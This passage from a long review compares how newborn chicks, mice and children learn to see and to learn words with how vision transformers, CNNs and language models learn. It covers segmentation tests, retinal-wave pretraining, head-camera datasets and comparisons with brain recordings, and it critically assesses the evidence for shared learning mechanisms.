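The same laboratory found the clearest difference between chicks and artificial systems. *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation*, by Garimella, Pak and colleagues, uses an experiment in which Wood and Wood reared chicks with one object rotating in front of one picture. The object and the background always appeared together, so their joint appearance did not show where one ended and the other began.

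After five days, the chicks had to choose between their own object and a new one. Each object could appear on the familiar background or on either of two new ones, and from the familiar angle or turned by 30 or 60 degrees. The chicks chose well above chance with every combination of familiar and new backgrounds, even when their own object was on a new background and the new object was on the familiar one.

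The researchers then placed artificial agents in a virtual copy of the chamber. The agents learned by reinforcement, and their reward at each moment was the share of their field of view that the object filled. This encouraged them to approach the object, as an imprinted chick does. There were 30 agents of each basic design, and almost all learned to do this.

None of the agents solved the recognition task. They performed at chance whether both objects were on new backgrounds or both were on the familiar one. They seem to have chosen almost entirely by background.

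Larger visual networks, ten times as much training, and a short-term memory did not help, and neither did an artificial retina that responded only to changes in brightness. Such a retina makes a moving object stand out if the observer keeps still, but when the observer moves, the whole background changes too. That may be why it did not help these agents.

Most of the agents used CNNs, including those whose visual networks had first learned from simulated chick views with a temporal objective. Some instead used transformers that other groups had trained on far more images than any chick sees (DINOv2, Segment Anything and a model trained on video from head-worn cameras), and these agents also failed.

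However, Garimella and colleagues found attention heads in the pretrained networks that correctly separated objects from backgrounds. They suspect that the agents had useful features but didn't learn which ones to use. The reward did little to teach them this, because during rearing an agent could get just as much reward by approaching the background picture.

The paper concludes that the learning algorithms of animals and machines do not match. Two years later, two of its authors, Justin and Samantha Wood, argued together with Pandey that brains and transformers learn in common ways. The conclusions differ partly because the tests were different. The earlier studies of viewpoint mostly relied on labelled probes, whereas the agents in this paper had to decide where to go, as the chicks did.

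The obvious next experiment is to train ViT-CoT on the views from this chamber and then use it to guide an agent. The group's later papers on shape and retinal waves do not report this experiment. The test is public, so anyone can try it.

### What chicks hatch with

Chicks begin life with preferences that these models lack. Giorgio Vallortigara and colleagues have shown that chicks with no visual experience will approach dots that move like a walking animal rather than dots that move in other ways. Newly hatched chicks also tend to prefer face-like patterns. In *Predisposed and learned preferences for multipoint visual statistics*, Zanon, Lemaire and colleagues (2026) studied preferences for patterns that differed in how the brightness of several points varied together, and suggest that newly hatched chicks may favour statistically simpler patterns.

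A preference of this kind could affect learning without giving the chick knowledge of any particular object. A chick that attends to certain movements will look at some things more than others, and so choose some of its own training data, whereas the virtual agent moved at random.

Chicks may also hatch with ways of separating objects from their surroundings. Garimella and colleagues call the use of motion to do this a "primitive" of object perception, and suggest that it lets newborns separate an object from a background that always appears with it. The belief in hidden objects described in *Wood's new preprint on object permanence* may be innate too.

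Pandey and colleagues, of the Indiana group, write in *Computational origins of shape perception* that both sides of the debate accept innate biases. They disagree over whether those biases concern specific things such as objects and shapes. In *Using digital twins to probe the origins of intelligence*, Samantha Wood (2026) pairs general networks with specialised bodies. That pairing could accommodate an innate retina or way of moving, but it is harder to see how it would explain a preference for faces or a belief that hidden objects still exist, unless some innate structure is also in the brain.

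### How much independent support there is

The evidence that ViTs match chicks on line drawings comes from one laboratory, which produced the chick data, the virtual chambers and the models. The scrambled-film experiment with rats is independent evidence that smooth visual experience matters in early development, but it measured neural activity rather than object recognition and did not compare the rats with a transformer.

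Independent replication would be especially useful here because small choices in training can change the result. In the shape study, colour jitter alone made a one-layer ViT succeed where it had otherwise failed. Another group could rear new chicks and train new networks on a wider range of line drawings, deciding in advance how to train the networks and what would count as failure.

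## Training transformers on simulated retinal waves

Chicks can see when they hatch, so experiments that begin at hatching can't show how the visual system acquired its first structure. Part of that structure may come from retinal waves, bursts of activity that spread across the retina before the eyes open. They occur about once a minute in most common vertebrates, including chicks, according to *On the Role of LGN/V1 Spontaneous Activity as an Innate Learning Pattern* (2021).

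The retina generates these waves without light. *A toolbox for navigating and analyzing the spatiotemporal properties of retinal waves* (2025) describes three stages in mice. The first begins a few days before birth. In the second, which lasts for about ten days after birth, starburst amacrine cells drive the waves by exciting one another with acetylcholine. In the third, the waves are faster and depend on glutamate. Mice open their eyes at about two weeks, so most of their "prenatal" waves happen after birth.

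In 2012, Ackman and colleagues imaged retinal waves in living mice and found that they drive matching waves in the superior colliculus, a midbrain area that receives axons from the retina. *An Evolutionarily Conserved Mechanism for Activity-Dependent Visual Circuit Development* (2016) suggests that this activity could serve as a template for wiring later stages of the visual system.

Pandey and colleagues contrast "instructional" theories, in which genes specify the layout of a newborn's visual system, with "selectional" theories, in which genes build a flexible learner that acquires the layout by adapting to activity such as retinal waves. The terms are confusing because neuroscientists also call the waves "instructive" if their pattern shapes the wiring, and "permissive" if neurons merely need some activity to develop. Feller (2009), in *Retinal waves are likely to instruct the formation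 of eye-specific retinogeniculate projections*, argued for an instructive role in separating the connections from the two eyes, which would favour selectional theories over instructional ones.

In *Innate Visual Learning through Spontaneous Activity Patterns*, Albert, Schnabel and Field (2008) also proposed a middle position, "innate learning", in which the developing brain generates its own training patterns and learns from them the same way it later learns from the world.

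### Earlier models

Albert and colleagues applied independent component analysis, which looks for features that are as statistically independent of one another as possible, to images of simulated retinal waves. It learned oriented edge filters like those of V1 neurons. It learned similar filters from photographs of nature and from abstract blobs, but not from noise in which only pairs of pixels were correlated, so the sharp fronts of the waves seem to matter.

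In *Slow Feature Analysis on Retinal Waves Leads to V1 Complex Cells*, Dähne, Wilbert and Wiskott (2014) trained an algorithm on moving retinal waves to find features that change slowly over time. Of the 50 slowest features, 45 met the usual criterion for complex cells, because their response to a striped pattern depended little on the exact position of the stripes.

Other groups used CNNs. In *ReWaRD*, Cappell, Stoll and colleagues (2023) trained a CNN to identify which simulator settings had produced a wave, and its first layer developed edge filters. In *Unsupervised learning on spontaneous retinal activity leads to efficient neural representation geometry*, Ligeralde, Kuang and colleagues (2023) found that training a CNN on waves first made it better at recognising objects that had shifted position.

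Dähne and colleagues had already used moving waves and a temporal learning objective, which Pandey and colleagues overlook when they write that earlier studies used static images and no temporal objective. Pandey and colleagues added a transformer, which lacks a CNN's built-in local filters, and tested more than the first stage of vision.

### The January 2026 experiment

Their waves came from a simulator that Godfrey and Swindale developed in *Retinal Wave Behavior through Activity-Dependent Refractory Periods* (2007). In the simulator, amacrine cells fire spontaneously and excite their neighbours. A cell that receives more input while active takes longer to recover before firing again, so successive waves start in different places and stop at different borders.

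Pandey and colleagues generated 160,000 frames of simulated retinal waves, using settings based on recordings from chicks. If three frames span 300 milliseconds, as their training method assumes, this is about four and a half hours of activity. They trained three versions of ViT-CoT, the time-based transformer from the chick studies, with four, five and six layers (23.0, 29.5 and 36.4 million parameters). Each version went through the frames 100 times. The researchers then froze its weights and looked for three signatures of newborn visual systems.

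To test for edges, they showed the networks striped patterns at ten orientations from 0° to 90°. They compared each layer's table of similarities between patterns with an ideal table in which similarity halves with every 10° of difference, from 0.5 at 10° to 0.25 at 20° and about 0.002 at 90°. A layer scores high if its similarities follow the same order.

To test for shape, they again measured whether the networks grouped objects by shape or by colour, this time layer by layer. The objects came in four shapes and four colours.

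To measure receptive fields, they took the tokens at the centre of the image and calculated how much a small change in each pixel would affect them. The size of the receptive field is then

size = Σ gᵢ × (distance of pixel i from the centre of sensitivity)²

where gᵢ is pixel i's share of the total sensitivity. If all the sensitivity were split equally between two pixels 10 apart, each would be 5 from the centre and the size would be 25. If they were 20 apart, it would be 100.

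| Signature | Before training | After training on waves | After training on scrambled waves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edges | Absent from every layer | Strong in early layers | Absent |
| Shape | Objects grouped by colour | Objects grouped by shape, especially in later layers | Absent |
| Receptive fields | Similar size in every layer | Larger in later layers | Little growth across layers |

The results were similar for all three network sizes. All three signatures became stronger as the number of training frames rose from 10,000 to 160,000, so they depended on learning and not just on the transformer's design.

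In their *Cognition* paper, which covers only edges, Pandey and colleagues report that orientation selectivity also emerged under different training conditions and with simulated waves from several species. They present this as support for "blind evolution-like (variation + selection) fitting". That phrase is an odd description of a transformer trained in the usual way, because gradient descent calculates which direction to move each weight instead of trying random variations.

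### Shape without colour

Retinal waves have no colour, which may explain much of the shape result. In the training images that Cappell and colleagues made with the same simulator, every pixel is either black or white. If the ViTs received similar frames, the red, green and blue values of each pixel were always equal. Consider a unit in the first layer that receives a single pixel:

output = w₁ × red + w₂ × green + w₃ × blue

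When the three inputs are always equal, the three weights have the same gradient, so training changes them all by the same amount. Suppose they start at 0.3, −0.1 and 0.1, and training adds 2 to each. The unit's response to pure red rises from 0.3 to 2.3, and to pure green from −0.1 to 1.9. The difference between red and green is still 0.4, but it is now small compared with the response to either. The network has learned nothing about colour, and the colour differences in its random initial weights now matter less.

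The test objects differed only in shape and colour, so a network that ignores colour can group them by little except shape. Even a program that turned the pictures grey and compared their pixels would get a high shape score if the four colours were equally bright. The score therefore can't distinguish a network that has learned about shape from one that has only become insensitive to colour.

The scrambled frames also had no colour, yet networks trained on them did not come to group objects by shape, so colourless images alone are not enough to produce a shape preference. But scrambling also leaves the networks little to learn from with this training objective, so the control doesn't rule out that a ViT would develop a shape preference from any colourless video with smooth motion.

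The group's work suggests that it would, since their ViTs also came to prefer shape after training on colourless head-camera video. A useful further test would give each simulated wave a colour that lasted from frame to frame. Colour would then help the network match neighbouring frames, and the network might again group objects by colour.

Chicks readily learn the colour of the object they imprint on, so it is also unclear whether a newborn should be insensitive to colour.

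### How specific are the signatures?

Edge sensitivity is one of the easiest properties to produce in a system that learns from images. Cappell and colleagues compared training on retinal waves with training on fractals, computer-generated geometric patterns that no retina produces. On Brain-Score's V1 benchmarks, a CNN trained on fractals scored 0.57, one trained on ImageNet scored 0.54, and one trained on waves scored 0.43 to 0.44. Dähne and colleagues also obtained orientation-tuned units from images of noise that they shifted or rotated over time. Edge sensitivity in a ViT therefore shows that it has learned from structured images, as have many systems that aren't considered especially brain-like.

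The edge test is also less demanding than finding V1-like neurons. Pandey and colleagues averaged the vectors for all the patches before comparing orientations, so the test ignores where an edge is. It also doesn't show that any single unit prefers one orientation, as a V1 neuron does. And because the patterns stopped at 90°, the test couldn't check whether the networks treat a line at 170° as close to one at 0°, as a true code for orientation should.

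Receptive fields that grow from layer to layer are a natural result of self-attention combining patches. The untrained networks did not show this growth, so training contributed to it. But the experiment compared waves only with scrambled waves, and other smooth videos might have had the same effect.

Pandey and colleagues cite a review for their claim that all three signatures are present at birth, but the two experiments they cite for shape sensitivity in later visual areas tested monkeys and people well past infancy. The evidence that newborns have this signature is therefore weaker than the evidence for edges or for the layout of visual areas, which researchers have found in newborn monkeys.

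### What blocking the waves does

Pandey and colleagues argue that if adapting to prenatal activity is sufficient to reproduce the organisation of newborn visual systems, "it is unnecessary to postulate a central role for genes". But their result shows only that such learning is sufficient in a model. Finding out whether animals also rely on genetic instructions requires experiments on animals, which have given a clear answer for at least one part of the layout.

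Axons from the retina have to connect to the brain in an orderly map, so that neighbouring neurons respond to neighbouring parts of the scene. Proteins called ephrins and their receptors first guide the axons. The concentrations of these proteins change gradually across the retina and the superior colliculus, and where an axon stops growing depends on them. *The Mouse Superior Colliculus* (2018) describes how some axons end up in the wrong place when researchers disrupt these signals in mice. Retinal waves then refine the map, according to *Interactions between Guidance Cues and Neuronal Activity* (2023).

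In *Different roles of axon guidance cues and patterned spontaneous activity*, Liu, Wang and Cang (2014) compared mutant mice to separate the effects of ephrins, which are axon guidance cues, from those of retinal waves. In mice without two of the main ephrins, neurons in the superior colliculus had normal orientation tuning, but their receptive fields averaged 895 square degrees, compared with 516 in normal mice. In mice with altered waves, receptive fields were also too large, but the regions that responded to light and dark didn't overlap properly, and earlier work had found abnormal tuning for direction and orientation. Waves therefore seem to affect some kinds of selectivity that ephrins don't.

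Results from mice with altered waves are hard to interpret, however. These mice lack part of an acetylcholine receptor throughout the body, and the receptor also has functions in the brain. They still have waves, possibly more often than normal mice. Part of their abnormal tuning may also begin in the eye, since *The influence of spontaneous and visual activity* (2022) reports that their retinas almost entirely lack selectivity for horizontal motion.

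In *Disruption of Cholinergic Retinal Waves Alters Visual Cortex Development and Function*, Burbridge, Ratliff and colleagues (2024) avoided most of these problems by deleting the receptor from only part of the retina. In the corresponding part of V1, wave frequency fell from 1.5 to 0.83 a minute, and waves lasted about 4 seconds instead of 17. Some weeks later, neurons there responded best to objects an average of 22° above eye level, compared with 40° in normal mice, and their preferences varied more. The map was abnormal, but other features of the neurons' receptive fields were spared. The estimate for the mutants comes from only 15 neurons in five mice.

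A ViT doesn't have to learn the retinotopic map, because its patches and position codes preserve the layout of the image. The network receives the waves already in the right arrangement, whereas animals need both ephrins and waves to form the map. The ViT is therefore an awkward model of this part of development. The simulations by Raghavan and Thomson that Pandey and colleagues cite are more relevant, because in them waves and a local learning rule produced an orderly map.

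The evidence from animals is less clear for orientation selectivity, which the ViT did have to learn. *Does experience provide a permissive or instructive influence* (2018) notes that ferrets reared in the dark develop it, so it doesn't require vision. Genes and spontaneous activity both remain possible causes. Dähne and colleagues cite experiments in which chemically abolishing retinal waves impaired orientation selectivity, but Burbridge and colleagues warn that drugs for suppressing the waves also act outside the retina and are often toxic to neurons. *Development and organization of the retinal orientation selectivity map* (2024) cites evidence that abolishing both spontaneous and visual activity impairs the adult arrangement of orientation preferences in the cortex. Some of that spontaneous activity may begin in the cortex rather than the retina, since *The Wiring of Developing Sensory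 Circuits* (2016) reports that bursts involving more than 80% of the cells in a patch of V1 continue unchanged after researchers remove an eye.

The best biological support for a general learner comes from experiments that redirected axons from the retina to the auditory pathway. The auditory cortex then developed groups of orientation-selective neurons like those in V1. *Interneuron and glial mechanisms underlying V1 orientation map dynamics* (2026) takes this as a sign that spontaneous input can determine how the cortex organises itself. The redirected axons would also have carried ordinary visual signals once the eyes opened, so retinal waves may not be the only cause. But the result is hard to explain if genes specify orientation selectivity only in the visual cortex.

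Researchers could bring the model closer to these experiments by altering its waves in the same ways. If they made the waves rarer and shorter in one part of the simulated retina, as Burbridge and colleagues did in mice, they could test whether the ViT lost its orientation selectivity there. They could also partly jumble the arrangement of its input pixels, so that it had to learn the map as well as the edges.

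## Models trained on what children see and hear

Researchers can't control everything a human infant sees, as they can with chicks, so they record a child's experience with a small head-mounted camera and train a network on the video. This can show what a network is able to learn from a child's surroundings, but not which parts of those surroundings the child needed, because the researchers never remove any of them.

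Much of the early work used video from cameras that three children wore for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months (*SAYCam*, Sullivan, Mei and colleagues, 2021). Orhan, Gupta and Lake trained networks on this video without labels and found that the networks learned useful high-level visual features (*Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child*, 2020).

### Visual categories from head-camera video

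Orhan and Lake (2023) followed with a larger study, *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, which mainly used ViTs. They trained a separate model on each child's video, at five frames a second, then froze it and tested its features on nine tasks, such as naming objects, recognising places and outlining things in photographs. The table gives one ViT design's average scores as a percentage of its scores after training on all of ImageNet.

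| Training data | Relative score |
|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 18.6% |
| Child Y, 137 hours | 64.5% |
| Adults' head cameras, 200 hours | 65.6% |
| Child A, 141 hours | 66.5% |
| Child S, 194 hours | 69.7% |
| A tenth of ImageNet | 69.7% |
| All three children, 472 hours | 70.2% |
| Short YouTube clips, 200 hours | 74.5% |

Most of these differences are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, but the gap between every trained model and the untrained one is large. A ViT can evidently learn a good deal about objects and places from a few weeks' worth of one child's visual experience. A CNN trained the same way did about as well, so the result isn't specific to transformers.

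The amount of video seems to matter less than its variety. A network trained on Child S's recordings, which contain about 3.5 million frames, did no better than one trained on about 130,000 varied photographs. Adding the other two children's video barely helped.

The models were also more sensitive to backgrounds than the ImageNet model. Orhan and Lake suspect that a network has to see objects against many backgrounds before it learns to ignore the background. Chicks don't seem to need this, since those in the Indiana group's segmentation experiment had seen their object against only one background.

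### Predicting motion instead of training a probe

Most of Orhan and Lake's tests trained a readout on labelled examples. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* describes a ViT that needs no labels at any stage. It trained on 868 hours of video from 34 children in BabyView, a newer collection with better cameras.

The network receives one frame of video and a tenth of the patches from a second frame, taken 150 to 450 milliseconds later, and has to fill in the rest of the second frame. The first frame shows what everything looks like, so the patches from the second mainly give clues about what moved.

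The researchers then use the trained network to run small hypothetical experiments. They find the outline of a cup by shifting one patch of it and having the network predict the rest of the picture. Whatever moves with the patch counts as part of the cup. They use similar procedures to track points between frames and to judge which of two points is farther away.

The network judged depth correctly more than 90% of the time. It outlined objects about as well as several systems trained on human-drawn outlines, though not as well as the best one. A version trained on 132 hours of video from a single child did about as well on most tasks, even when it went through the video only once, in roughly the order the child experienced it. This is much closer to a child's situation than going through the same images a hundred times.

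The training objective mattered a great deal. V-JEPA 2, which predicts well in other settings, did worse at tracking points when the researchers trained it on BabyView. It also scored lower than the new network on a test of simple physics, where the new network's score was nearly perfect. That test was lenient, however, because the network was given the final position of the hand in the scene, and its prediction counted as correct if it was closer to the true outcome than the starting frame was.

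The hypothetical experiments mattered as much as the objective. When the researchers replaced them with ordinary feature matching, the network did only about as well as other self-supervised models. The researchers designed these procedures by hand, and they suggest that evolution may have built something similar into the brain. On this account, a child learns how the world looks and moves but is born with ways of querying that knowledge. The paper therefore supports the idea of learning from limited experience, but not the idea that a general-purpose transformer is all a newborn needs.

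The network also predicted adult brain activity well. Training on BabyView instead of the usual videos lowered V-JEPA 2's predictivity in higher visual areas by 10.4%, but the new network's by only about 2%. The new network's match with early visual areas matured first, as DINOv3's did. The researchers did not give children the same tests, so they can't say whether the network's abilities appear in the same order as children's.

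### An infant's eyesight

Footage from a child's head camera is sharper and more colourful than what a young infant can see. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision*, reviewed measurements of how eyesight changes from birth to age 25 and turned them into filters for training images. The images were blurred, nearly colourless and missing faint contrasts early in training, then gradually became normal. In one version, each pass through the images represented two months of life.

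Lu and colleagues then tested whether the networks identified objects by shape or texture when the two conflicted. Four-year-olds choose the shape about 90% of the time, nearly as often as adults. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary images chose it 34% of the time. When trained on the developmental diet, the same network chose it between 70% and 90% of the time, depending on the settings. The 70% version was slightly more accurate than the ordinary network at recognising objects (65.0% against 63.0%). A version that reached 83% lost about four percentage points of accuracy.

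Blur contributed little, although it had received most of the attention in earlier research. Blur alone raised the preference for shape from 34% to 41%, and adding the colour filter raised it to 44%. The contrast filter raised it to 73%. Fine texture often consists of faint contrasts, so this filter probably removes much of the texture and leaves the outlines. The small effect of colour doesn't contradict the Indiana group's finding that ViTs trained without colour come to prefer shape, because that group tested shape against colour rather than texture.

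A network that chooses shape over texture doesn't necessarily perceive shape well, as the visual anagrams showed. But Lu and colleagues also tested their networks on shapes hidden in the layout of a scene. The diet raised ResNet-50's score on this test from 8.7% to 36.2%, higher than that of any other model they tested, including much larger ones. The network still fell far short of people, who find such shapes easily.

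The diet increased the preference for shape in all nine architectures that Lu and colleagues tried, including both CNNs and ViTs. Some of the difference between human and artificial vision therefore seems to come from the training images rather than from how the networks process them. However, the experiment imitated only an infant's eyesight. The networks still learned from a million labelled photographs, which infants don't have.

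### Connecting words to what a child sees

In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), Vong, Wang, Orhan and Lake used head-camera recordings to study word learning. Their model learned to match images with words, as CLIP does. According to O'Doherty's university lecture *Modelling Infant Development* (2026), the training set contained 600,000 frames and 37,500 utterances from 61 hours of one child's video. CLIP learned from 400 million pairs of images and text.

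The model learned to associate some words with the right objects, so a child's experience contains enough information to start learning words without special knowledge of language. But as O'Doherty points out, nobody compared the model's word learning with the child's, so children may not learn words this way.

A larger test was less encouraging. In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) trained two kinds of model on 863 hours of BabyView video. One worked like CLIP, and the other, based on the LLaVA system, learned to generate the words that went with each image. Both used transformers for images and text. Lin and colleagues then trained the same models on three other collections of roughly similar size.

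They measured how well the words in each collection matched the images by comparing real pairs with randomly shuffled ones. A score of 0 means the real and shuffled pairs are indistinguishable, and 1 means they are completely distinct. The models then took a test of nouns, adjectives and grammar in which guessing would score 50%.

| Training data | Match between words and images | CLIP-style model | LLaVA-style model |
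|---|---|---|---|
| BabyView | 0.012 | 53.6% | 50.5% |
| Adults' head cameras | 0.017 | 50.8% | 49.3% |
| Instructional videos | 0.193 | 56.1% | 51.5% |
| Captioned photographs | 0.916 | 66.5% | 61.9% |

The models trained on children's video showed almost no learning on the test. CLIP and a large version of LLaVA, which were trained on web data, did far better, scoring 78.8% and 93.4%.

Lin and colleagues attribute this to the loose connection between what people say to children and what the children are looking at. A parent who says "let's find your shoes" is usually talking about something out of sight. To test this, Lin and colleagues shuffled the photographs' captions. The CLIP-style model's score fell steadily as they shuffled more of them, and reached chance when every caption was wrong.

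That shows the match matters, but it may not be the whole explanation. With three-quarters of the captions shuffled, the model still scored 61.2%, well above its score with BabyView. Unlike captioned photographs, children's video is also often blurred and repeatedly shows the same few rooms, and the average utterance is half as long as a caption. Transcription adds errors too. *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience* (2025), which analysed 325 hours of speech from BabyView, reports a word error rate of 35%. Lin and colleagues used different software and kept only the clearer utterances, but they probably didn't remove every mistake.

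A model could still learn something about language from the transcripts. A text-only transformer trained on them scored 72.4% on separate tests of grammar and meaning, where chance was again 50%. Training it further with the video lowered its score to 71.4%. The models' main difficulty was connecting the words to the scene.

Children have help with this that the models lacked. They can follow a parent's gaze or pointing finger, remember what happened a minute ago, and pick things up while someone talks about them. Lin and colleagues list all of these as possible improvements to the models. If they are right, a child and a transformer given the same video and speech learn different things partly because the child uses more of the information in them. The child also has information that a camera can't record, such as how an object feels in the hand.

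### Comparing networks with infants' brains

Most comparisons between networks and brains use recordings from adults. In *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months*, O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026) scanned 130 babies of about two months old while they were awake and looking at pictures. They got usable data from 101 of these babies, from 44 babies at nine months, and from 17 adults. The 36 pictures showed 12 kinds of thing, including cats, trees and rubber ducks.

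Using RSA, the researchers found that the two-month-olds' ventral visual cortex already grouped the pictures by category, even after they controlled for size, colour and two simple measures of shape. Its pattern of similarities correlated with the adults' at 0.58, and by nine months the correlation was 0.65. The distinction between living and non-living things was weak at two months and much stronger by nine months.

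The researchers compared the babies' brain activity with three versions of AlexNet, a CNN: one untrained, one trained on labelled photographs, and one trained without labels. The trained networks matched the brain activity better than the untrained one at every age, and the ventral cortex was most similar to their deep layers. The study did not include a ViT, but a trained one might match just as well, given how much trained networks have in common.

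O'Doherty and colleagues say that the categories in two-month-olds' brains might reflect rapid learning, or a biological mechanism that prepares the cortex to distinguish categories from birth. The match with AlexNet, which was trained on ImageNet, doesn't show which explanation is right. The study also measured what the babies' brains represented, not how fast they had learned it. It therefore doesn't establish the team leader's claim, in Trinity College Dublin's *I see a rubber duck* (2026), that "babies learn much more quickly than today's AI models".

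The results also complicate the idea that the brain matures in the order in which DINOv3 came to resemble it, starting with V1 and moving outward. V1 was the most adult-like region at two months. But the lateral occipital cortex had no reliable pattern at two months and only a weak one at nine, although the ventral category areas, which come after it in the visual hierarchy, had already developed categories.

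### Language in children's brains

*Emergence of Language in the Developing Brain* (Evanson, Bulteau and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison for language. The researchers recorded from 7,427 electrodes in 46 French-speaking epilepsy patients, aged 2 to 46, who listened to *The Little Prince*. They could detect speech sounds in the brain activity of every age group, including the two- to five-year-olds. Features of whole words, such as how common a word is or whether it is a noun, were harder to detect in the youngest group and appeared in fewer regions.

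The researchers then used two transformers: wav2vec 2.0, which learns from recorded speech, and Llama 3.1, which learns from text. Training made both more similar to the brain at every age. For Llama, the increase in similarity was larger in the two older groups than in the youngest (p = 0.02 and p = 0.04). Evanson and colleagues conclude that language representations "evolve in similar ways" in children and in language models during training.

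The evidence for a shared course of development is weaker than that suggests, because the researchers compared each model only before and after training and didn't track the order in which it learned anything. The simple word features also showed the same difference between age groups. A trained language model represents those features, among many others, so its better match with older brains may show little more than that older children process words more fully. The youngest children may also have followed less of the story. Poorer recordings are a less likely explanation, because the researchers could decode speech sounds about equally well at all ages.

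In a small study from November 2026, a language model's features predicted brain responses less well in children with higher literacy scores. *Contextual language representations link narrative processing to language and literacy in children* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used these features to predict 16 schoolchildren's fMRI responses to a four-minute Cantonese story. The more literate children's brains were not necessarily less like the model. The researchers fitted each prediction to the other children's brains, so a child whose responses were unusual would score low for that reason alone. Seven of the 16 had a specific learning disorder, which makes the result hard to generalise.

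### How much do children and models receive?

*Zero-shot World Models* assumes that a child is awake for ten hours a day. At that rate, a two-year-old has had about 7,300 hours of visual experience. The head-camera studies used a small part of that.

| Training video | Hours | Share of two years awake |
|---|---|---|
| Vong and colleagues, one child | 61 | 0.8% |
| Zero-shot world model, one child | 132 | 1.8% |
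| Orhan and Lake, child S | 194 | 2.7% |
| Zero-shot world model, 34 children | 868 | 11.9% |

These models therefore had less visual experience than a toddler, although most of them went through it many times. Even networks trained on photographs don't always get more images than a child. At ten images a second, the rate used in the estimate for chicks, a two-year-old has seen about 260 million, around 200 times as many as ImageNet contains. DINOv3 was trained on more, 1.7 billion photographs, and they are far more varied than what one child sees at home. For vision, then, the amount of data is not a strong argument against common learning. A stronger one is that models trained with standard methods learn much less from a child's video than from the same amount of varied material.

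Language models, by contrast, can train on far more words than children hear. Evanson and colleagues write that a child needs only a few million words to acquire language, while Llama 3.1 trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Even if a child hears 100 million words in the first ten years, a more generous estimate, Llama received over 150,000 times as much. The gap is much smaller for wav2vec 2.0, which trained on 53,000 hours of speech, or roughly 500 million words. *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning* asks whether machines that learn from billions or trillions of words can explain how children learn from millions.

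A large language model's fluency can't show whether transformers and children learn in common ways, because the model's experience is so unlike a child's. Models trained on a child-sized amount of text are a fairer comparison, but their input is clean written sentences instead of noisy speech. When Lin and colleagues trained transformers on input closer to what children see and hear, the models did not learn what the words referred to. This is evidence against the idea that transformers trained with those methods learn as children do, though a method that made better use of gaze, memory or action might do better.

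All of these comparisons take the experience from one group of children and the brain scans from another, and the tests often don't involve children. In her lecture, O'Doherty proposes recording as much as possible of a single child's waking life while repeatedly scanning that child's brain and tracking which words the child knows. Researchers could then train a model on that experience and compare it with the same child.
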